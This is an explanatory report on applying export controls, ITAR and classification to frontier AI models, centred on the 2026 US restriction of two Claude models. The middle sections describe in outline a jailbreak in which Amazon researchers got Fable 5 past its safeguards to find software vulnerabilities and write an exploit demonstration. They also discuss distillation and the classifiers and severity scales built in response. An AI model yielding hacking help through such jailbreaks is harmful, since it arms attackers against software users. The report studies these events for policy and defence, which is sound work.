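# Export controls, classification and secure enclaves for frontier AI models

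## What are frontier models, and what do export controls do?

Export controls are laws that require people to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. The United States has used them for decades on missile parts, machine tools and encryption, and since 2022 on the chips that train the most advanced AI systems. A newer idea is to apply them to the AI models themselves, especially frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are examples. In June 2026 the US government enforced export controls on access to AI models for the first time, against two versions of Claude. A government could go further by requiring companies to keep such models in guarded facilities, or by classifying the models as secrets.

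Governments have two main reasons to control exports of frontier models. One is to keep adversaries from using them for dangerous purposes, such as breaking into computer networks, making biological weapons or planning military operations. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) reads the June order as a response to worries about cyberattacks. The other reason is to protect a technical lead by preventing a rival country from copying what American companies spent heavily to develop. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the first export rule for AI models and stated its purpose only in broad terms, as protecting national security and foreign policy interests.

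These aims sometimes require different rules. Someone can use one dangerous answer from a model to do harm without possessing the model, whereas a rival laboratory mostly wants the model itself. A strict rule can also damage the lead it is meant to protect. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the models' inner workings would shut out many of the foreign researchers American AI companies depend on.

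### Weights, and how a model reaches people

Training a frontier model produces a file of billions of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture (the plan for how the numbers combine) and enough computers can run the model. The file is expensive to make but cheap to copy, which is the main reason people who want to control AI models start with the weights.

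Some developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. After release, the developer cannot take the weights back or see what people do with them.

The strongest American models mostly reach the public through hosted access, which means the weights stay on the provider's servers. A user sends a prompt over the internet, and the servers run the model and send back only the answer. The provider can watch for misuse and cut off access. For example, Anthropic withdrew both of its models worldwide within hours of receiving the June order.

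A provider can also install a copy of the model at a customer's site, such as the data centre of a bank or ministry that will not send its data elsewhere. The weights then sit on machines that somebody else runs, protected by a contract and perhaps by encryption. A case from the chip industry suggests what export controls can do about such copies. In May 2025 BIS told three makers of chip-design software that they now needed a licence to supply China. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), the restriction left alone the copies already installed in China but cut off updates, patches and other services. A model on a foreign customer's machines would probably also keep running but slowly go out of date.

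Developers safeguard their models by training them to decline dangerous requests, checking prompts and answers with filters, and monitoring accounts. A jailbreak gets a model to do what these safeguards should block, often by wording the request cleverly or disguising it. The central factual dispute in the June affair was how serious one particular jailbreak was. Safeguards are much weaker once someone else has the weights, because the provider's filters run only on its own servers and anyone with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

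A developer can also get some of a model's abilities without its weights, through distillation. This involves asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June order, notes that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this to its models. A rule that covers only the weights therefore leaves a gap, though a distilled copy may not be as good as the original.

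### How the Export Administration Regulations work

The main US export rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS runs under a 2018 law called the Export Control Reform Act. They cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, as well as many purely commercial ones. *Part 732*, the official guide to using the rules, lists five facts that determine an exporter's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

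The exporter first has to know whether the item falls under the EAR at all. BIS's *Part 734* covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin anywhere in the world. It extends to many foreign products with enough controlled American content, generally more than 25 percent of the value, or more than 10 percent if the product is going to one of a few heavily sanctioned countries. The rules also cover some foreign products made with American technology.

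The EAR does not cover weapons on the State Department's list, which belong to a separate regime, or published software and information. The second exclusion is important for AI models because, on an ordinary reading, it covers weights that anyone can download. Even when an item is subject to the EAR, most of the work of deciding whether it needs a licence remains.

Next the exporter classifies the item. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code of digits and a letter. The chip-design software of 2025, for example, came under 3D991, where the 3 stands for electronics and the D for software. Exporters may classify their own products or ask BIS, which must answer. A company that gets the number wrong still needs any licence the correct number requires. Anything under the EAR without its own entry goes into a residual category called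 EAR99.

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS rescinded the rule that May, saying it "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* notes that the rule's worldwide licence requirements still appear in the EAR although the government has scrapped them. BIS also still publishes a provision that would cover models trained abroad on certain controlled chips, wherever the weights were going. Someone who read the regulations without knowing about the rescission could easily conclude that model weights need a licence today because of 4E091. With that entry out of use, a commercial model that fits no other entry would presumably be EAR99.

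Once an item is classified, the exporter checks its destination. Each ECCN lists reasons for control, such as national security, missile technology or anti-terrorism. The exporter looks these up in a table called the Country Chart, where an X in the cell for a given reason and country means the shipment needs a licence. The same item can therefore need a licence for one country but not for another. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria are not on the chart and have separate rules.

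Whether an item needs a licence also depends on who will receive it and what they will use it for. BIS publishes lists of companies and people who may not receive some or all items without a licence, and it restricts certain uses, such as weapons programmes. These restrictions apply to everything under the EAR, including EAR99 items, so an item that is not on the control list can still need a licence.

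If a licence requirement applies, the exporter checks whether one of the standing licence exceptions removes it. Exceptions are mostly available for requirements based on the control list and the chart, and seldom for those based on the end user or end use. Without an exception, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence and waits for a decision.

### What counts as an export

If an engineer at a San Francisco laboratory sends a weights file to a colleague in London, that is an export, which BIS defines as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". If the colleague then forwards the file to Singapore, that is a reexport, a transfer from one foreign country to another, and US rules still apply.

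Now suppose the engineer stays in San Francisco and opens the file for a teammate who has Indian citizenship and a US work visa. The teammate is a foreign person, which BIS defines as anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. (Foreign governments and organisations not set up under US law also count.) Giving a foreign person in the United States controlled technology or source code is a deemed export, even though nothing leaves the country. BIS treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which here is India. Sharing the file with the teammate would therefore need a licence only if exporting it to India did.

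Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a release of technology, which happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or learns it through a spoken or written exchange. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to a model's weights probably qualifies as a release. It is much more doubtful that a conversation with a hosted model qualifies, and a good deal of the legal argument about the June order depends on this question.

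An unclassified file can cross borders without counting as an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to an approved standard, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. Anyone who knowingly releases the contents by handing over the decryption key needs the same permission as for the contents themselves.

### Control by letter

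Adding an entry to the control list normally means writing a public rule. BIS can act much faster by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a stated export. The June 2026 order was one of these letters. BIS (2024) says that each letter sets out the items or activities it covers, how officials will judge applications and how to apply. BIS can send one over any national security or foreign policy concern. The requirement takes effect without public notice or comment and binds only the company that receives the letter. Ignoring it carries the same penalties as any other breach of the EAR.

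The letters used to target specific entities, according to Kirkland & Ellis, but the 2025 letters on chip-design software covered every company in China. A month earlier, BIS had also used a letter to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and other countries under arms embargoes.

BIS can also withdraw these letters quickly. Cadence, one of the software makers, received its letter on May 23, and by early July BIS had withdrawn the requirement with immediate effect, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). Kirkland & Ellis had seen the letters partly as leverage in trade talks over rare earth minerals and suggested that BIS might drop them if relations with China improved. This speed is useful in an emergency but makes it hard for companies to plan.

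### Arms rules and secrecy rules

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR, are the State Department's rules for weapons. They cover everything on the US Munitions List, which includes technical data about weapons as well as hardware. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* explains that a model's weights may count as technical data if someone designed or adapted the model for a listed weapon, and that helping a foreigner with such a system can need approval even if no files are transferred. ITAR is also stricter than the EAR about citizenship. If an engineer was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen, a release to that engineer is an export only to Canada under the EAR, but to both countries under ITAR. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that ITAR covers every citizenship a person "has held or holds". Many EAR items can go to friendly countries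 without a licence, but ITAR exports generally need a licence or a specific exemption even for close allies.

Classification restricts what anyone may know, including Americans, whereas export controls restrict what foreigners may receive. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, an authorised official can classify information whose disclosure could damage national security. Access then requires a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know. The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it, so an official could not simply classify a file that a private company had made for itself with its own money.

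The table below shows how all three regimes treat one weights file, assuming that an American company owns it and has not published it. The EAR penalties come from BIS's *Penalties*, the ITAR civil fine from Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025), and the ITAR criminal penalties from the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties*. The civil fines date from 2025 and still apply because the government made no inflation adjustment for 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). It is unclear what "twice the value of the transaction" would mean for a file that nobody bought. For a company with customers worldwide, losing its export privileges could well be worse than the fine, since other businesses would also be barred from taking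 part in its exports.

| Regime | Who decides | Who may hold the file | What a violation can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAR | The company classifies the file. BIS rules on licences and can add a requirement by letter. | US persons in the United States. Foreign persons if their country, identity and purpose trigger no licence requirement, or if they have a licence or exception. | Civil fine of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison and $1 million. Loss of export privileges. |
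| ITAR, if the model falls under the Munitions List | The State Department | US persons in the United States. Foreign persons only with a licence or under an exemption. | Civil fine of $1,271,078 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For wilful violations, up to 20 years in prison and $1 million. A ban on ITAR exports. |
| Classification, if the government owns or controls the file | An official with authority to classify | People with a clearance and a need to know, in approved facilities. US citizenship alone is not enough. | Loss of clearance. Up to 10 years in prison per count for many unlawful disclosures. Up to life, or in some cases death, for passing defence secrets to a foreign government. |

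## What happened when the United States put two Claude models under export control?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, especially to stop it from helping with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic had started in April for an earlier Mythos model. They were given access to find and repair software flaws before attackers found them.

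A source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials the release date several times and nobody had objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A week before the release, President Trump had issued an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government review new models before releasing them. Officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

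### From a phone call to a shutdown

The export controls followed a warning from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday, June 11, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model.

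Shortly after 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic asked what the threat was and left the models up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access, less than four days after Fable 5 became public.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, reexport or transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being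 diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but did not explain why that risk was pressing. Lawyers soon disputed whether BIS could control hosted access, and a customer with employees in Canada sued.

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, and some other press reports said that it covered green-card holders too. That appears to be a mistake, because the letter used the EAR's definition of a foreign person, which excludes permanent residents.

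The shutdown also affected the US government. The National Security Agency (NSA) has red teams that attack systems to find their weaknesses. These teams reportedly lost access to Mythos because they had been using it through Glasswing (Defense One, 2026).

### What did the jailbreak show?

The government's account came out the next day, mostly from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently left his post as the White House's AI czar and still advised Trump. In a post on X, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak of the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had "reluctantly" imposed the controls after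 Amodei refused.

Officials gave much the same account in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), saying they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". Amodei asked for more time and information but would not promise to pull the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

People close to Anthropic deny that the company ever refused to fix anything. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that Friday night, that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that if this were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

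Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. It says that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On this account, the jailbreak would have given an attacker nothing that other models did not already offer.

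Anthropic stands to benefit from that result, but others have reached it too. Several officials told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions any defender would ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

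Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos. That would be a far worse failure than the one Anthropic describes, but the officials offered no examples.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about what a more skilled attacker could have got out of Fable 5. Anthropic responds that outside testers and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It also concedes that someone will probably find one eventually. An official who considered Mythos-level hacking intolerable in the wrong hands could therefore accept everything Anthropic said about the report and still want Fable 5 withdrawn.

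The White House may also have acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). The source did not identify the group or say how it got in. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls.

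Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Glasswing, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of Chinese ties. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

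A worry about Chinese access fits the letter better than the jailbreak does. It matches the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence, and it would help explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5 when the model Amazon had jailbroken was Fable 5. But the only public evidence for it comes from unnamed sources.

### Who assessed the risk?

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself. Kessler said such assessments were the job of another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models.

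This is hard to reconcile with other accounts of CAISI's work. The New York Times reported that Commerce's review and testing of Fable 5 had found no significant concerns. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have tested both the original and later safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have made a new assessment in the day between Jassy's call and the letter, or Kessler may have meant an assessment of what the underlying model could do without safeguards; his answers leave both possibilities open.

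The NSA's role is also unclear. The Washington Post reported that the agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, but the New York Times reported that NSA officials had no part in Friday's decision. Politico reported that the agency checked Amazon's findings. All three reports could be true if the NSA gave advice and others made the decision.

Kessler also confirmed that no interagency review took place. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application. The Commerce Department can send an is-informed letter without their approval, so it could act within hours on a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler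 said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick sharper questions on June 18. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they requested the technical evaluations behind the order and the names of the people who prepared them. They also asked whether the department had tested every developer's models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted.

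### How the controls came off

Officials had not agreed on that last question. One told Axios on the first night that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Sacks said that a fix for the jailbreak would be enough. According to other press accounts, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

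Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials on Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. By June 18 the two sides were reportedly working on a deal.

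The government first eased the controls on June 26. In a second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and government agencies named in an annex. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for four days Fable 5 remained off while Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was back in use. That makes some sense if the government was mainly concerned about who was using the model, since it could vet a hundred institutions but not the general public.

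On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend access to more of its US and foreign Glasswing partners, although it no longer needed a licence to do so.

Anthropic had made one change to the product, adding a new filter, called a classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier stops that technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 then passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. It also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging, which Anthropic said it would work on reducing.

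The company also promised to give the government early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the testing. It said it would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It also promised to set up teams and supply computing power for joint research with the government, and to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

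Anthropic has also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft measures how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can obtain it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure.

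Lutnick stated the terms more briefly in his June 30 letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

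The promises probably matter more than the classifier. If Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the fix blocked some routine defensive work and made almost nobody safer. If the government is right, the fix stopped one jailbreak of a dangerous model, and other jailbreaks surely exist. Either way, officials gained early access to future models and a threat they could use again. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

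### Was Anthropic singled out?

Many people suspected that the order had less to do with Amazon's report than with a feud between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that would let it use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk in letters dated March 3, the first time an American company had received that label, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The designation keeps Claude out of the military and contractors' work for the Pentagon.

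The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate legal provisions, so Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, with different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional, writing that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore still exclude Claude.

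Lin's ruling gives some support to the suspicion about June, although it concerned a different department and a different decision. The day after the export order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted on X that he had thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon for good. The best evidence of unequal treatment is that OpenAI received no such letter, even though GPT-5.5 had the same worrying capability described in Amazon's report. Jassy had told Bessent that he was also concerned about other companies' frontier models.

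Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. An administration official gave Axios another reason for leaving other models alone, saying that none of them exceeded the level Mythos had set. The official added that any future model at that level would also have to go through the government. The release of OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 on June 26 supports this, because it went only to a short list of partners, at the government's request. Some officials had also been trying to end the feud and were pushing for a classified contract between Anthropic and the NSA.

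The administration was probably worried about Mythos-level hacking, and would have had the same worry about any company that reached that level first. That worry doesn't explain the 90-minute deadline and the lack of detail as well. A senior official told Fox Business that the administration had little trust in Anthropic after dealing with it, and months of public fighting had probably added to the distrust. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the Trump administration, said at the time that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

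## Is using a model over the internet an export?

The June order rested on the claim that an AI company exports its model when it lets a foreigner use it over the internet. The Commerce Department had never made this claim before. Under the current EAR, it is probably wrong for ordinary use, in which someone types a question and gets an answer, but no court has ruled on it.

Whether using a model over the internet is an export depends largely on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model. The law is fairly clear about weights and less clear about content. It gives the government the least support for restricting access, which is what the June letter did.

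### Weights

The EAR's usual rules on exports and deemed exports apply easily to model weights, because weights are a file that someone can send abroad or open for a foreign colleague. The AI Diffusion Rule covered weights but did not address whether a model, as distinct from its weights, counts as technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

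BIS removed that rule's entry for weights, 4E091, from the regulations in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS could still write a new entry. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category, 0Y521, once the agency knows which technical features of a model concern it.

A rule on weights would miss nearly everyone the June order was meant to stop, because users of a hosted model never receive the weights. The rule would mostly affect the provider's own foreign staff and any copies the provider sends to servers abroad. A Chinese intelligence officer could keep using the model, while a German engineer at the laboratory would have to wait for a licence to do her job. Rozenshtein adds that the engineer might be one of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

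### Can an answer be controlled technology?

If the worry is what a model tells people, controlling its answers seems natural. The EAR defines technology by its content, as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that this definition already covers AI answers, because it does not matter whether an engineer or a model produced the information. A working schematic for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. Rozenshtein thinks the same reasoning arguably covers answers that help someone build or use controlled cyberattack tools.

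This approach avoids a problem with hosted access, since the user plainly receives the answer. There is also some evidence that models can produce controlled material. The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the Just Security article, tested models from four leading US developers with help from an ITAR specialist. In response to straightforward questions, without jailbreaks, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one weapon category. However, the testers did not check the answers by building anything, and they used the ITAR's categories, not the EAR's.

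On this view the provider is the exporter. The EAR defines the exporter as the person in the United States who can "determine and control" the sending of the item, and the foreign user is the recipient. Civil liability is strict, so a company could be liable even if the user jailbroke its model. American AI companies may therefore have been exporting controlled technology without licences. Neither BIS nor the State Department has issued authoritative guidance on this question.

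The EAR does not cover published information, and models learn mostly from public material, so the EAR does not cover many of their answers. But a model can also combine scattered facts into something that nobody has published, and giving that answer to one user does not publish it.

Compliance is the harder problem. When Boeing ships aircraft parts, it knows what they are, who ordered them and where they are going, and its experts can spend hours classifying them. A hosted model writes a new answer every time, for a user who may be lying about who and where they are. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export if a South African reads it in the United States, and be forbidden to a Russian in Russia. The company would also have to work out whether the information was already public.

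No automated system can do all of this reliably. If a company refused every question about aerospace, advanced manufacturing and the many other fields the control lists touch, just to be safe, its model would be useless for a lot of legitimate research, and foreign competitors would presumably answer those questions anyway. The researchers therefore want regulators to focus on the most sensitive subjects rather than demand perfect compliance.

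A laboratory can control access more easily for its own staff, because it knows who they are. It can screen them, log what they ask the model, and limit who may use an unreleased model that does not yet have its safeguards. Universities and defence contractors already do similar things under technology control plans.

The legal argument about answers is good, but it supports a narrower rule than the one BIS imposed. Lutnick's letter named the two models but did not name any kind of answer, or any controlled item that an answer might help someone make. Harvard Law Review adds that BIS does not treat potential access to technology as a release, and answers the model has not yet written offer at most potential access.

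Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend again on the factual dispute about Amazon's jailbreak.

### The two grounds in the letter

The letter cited two legal provisions. One, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier model could well be such a technology, but the same section of the Act sets up an interagency process for identifying these technologies. In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, published by Rep. Liccardo's office, House members asked whether his department had followed that process. Kessler told Congress in July that no such review was required, according to S&P Global. He may have been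 thinking of the other provision, which covers particular exports rather than whole technologies.

That provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence to export an item when there is an unacceptable risk of the item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this worry a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) also calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

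It is impossible to know who is behind an account, and a Chinese agent might sign up as a Canadian. The government could cite this risk in reply, but the agent might just as well sign up as an American, and the order let Americans keep their access.

Both provisions let BIS require a licence for an export, but they also leave open whether using a hosted model is an export. Lutnick seems to have assumed that it is. In his second letter, which Semafor quoted, he wrote that trusted partners could now "access" Mythos 5, and then dropped the requirement for a licence to "export" the model to them.

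### Why access is probably not an export

For years BIS had told companies the opposite. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It also took the view that a company exports nothing by letting foreigners use a program on a US server, so long as they cannot download the program and do not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology (Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). Mayer Brown lists three of these advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Businesses had relied on them widely, and in June 2026 the opinions were still on the BIS website.

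An agency can depart from its own advisory opinion, but BIS did so by applying its new view to one company in a private letter. It did not announce a new interpretation or explain what was wrong with the old one.

The opinions leave one argument for treating the use of a model as an export, because they assume that the user receives no controlled technology. That assumption is safe for accounting software but less safe for a model that can write exploits. To make the argument, BIS would have to show that particular answers contain controlled technology, which brings back all the difficulties of controlling answers.

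The definition of a release is another obstacle. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. If that is not a release, BIS had no authority to keep foreigners inside the United States from using the model, because a deemed export requires a release. For users abroad, the government would need to argue that Anthropic had sent the model out of the country, even though those users received only text.

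The EAR also treats software more leniently than the June order did. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the version of a program that people can read, but expressly excludes object code, the version a computer runs. So a company can give a foreign employee in the United States a working copy of a program without making a deemed export, and someone who uses a hosted model receives much less than a working copy.

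Harvard Law Review also suggests a plausible defence under section 734.7, which excludes published software from the EAR. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, so it was public in a sense. This looks like the weakest of the objections, because the EAR treats software as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and Anthropic's customers never got a copy. The defence is weaker still for Mythos 5, which only a small group could use.

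The government's best argument for treating remote access as an export is distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. If a foreign laboratory can use its access to train a good imitation of the model, then access transfers the technology, though more slowly than exporting the model itself would.

The answer in Harvard Law Review relies on a comparison with object code. The EAR does not treat giving someone object code as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it with a lot of effort. It is hard to see why the possibility of laboriously copying a model should count for more.

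Anthropic says DeepSeek is already distilling its models. If so, BIS could reasonably want to stop it, and would have a reason to restrict bulk questioning by rival laboratories. But this does not make every conversation a release, since a programmer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 to find a bug has not copied the model.

### A bill and a lawsuit

Five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let BIS regulate "remote access" alongside exports. Lutnick then used that power although the bill had not become law. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through the internet or a cloud service, from a different location than the item, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Carelessly providing access would be enough for a breach,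 but the standard for criminal guilt would stay the same.

The bill would also amend 50 U.S.C. 4813(a)(15), the paragraph that provides for is-informed letters, so that these letters could cover remote access. This change would authorise letters much like the one Anthropic received.

The bill's supporters mostly had chips in mind. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, complained in the debate that China could use American technology through the cloud because export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Another Republican, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the bill was about people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. But the text isn't limited to those countries, so a Commerce Secretary could also use it against a customer in Canada or France.

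Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. The bill is good evidence of that but not proof, because Congress sometimes passes a law only to clarify existing law. Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that current law does not "explicitly" cover remote access.

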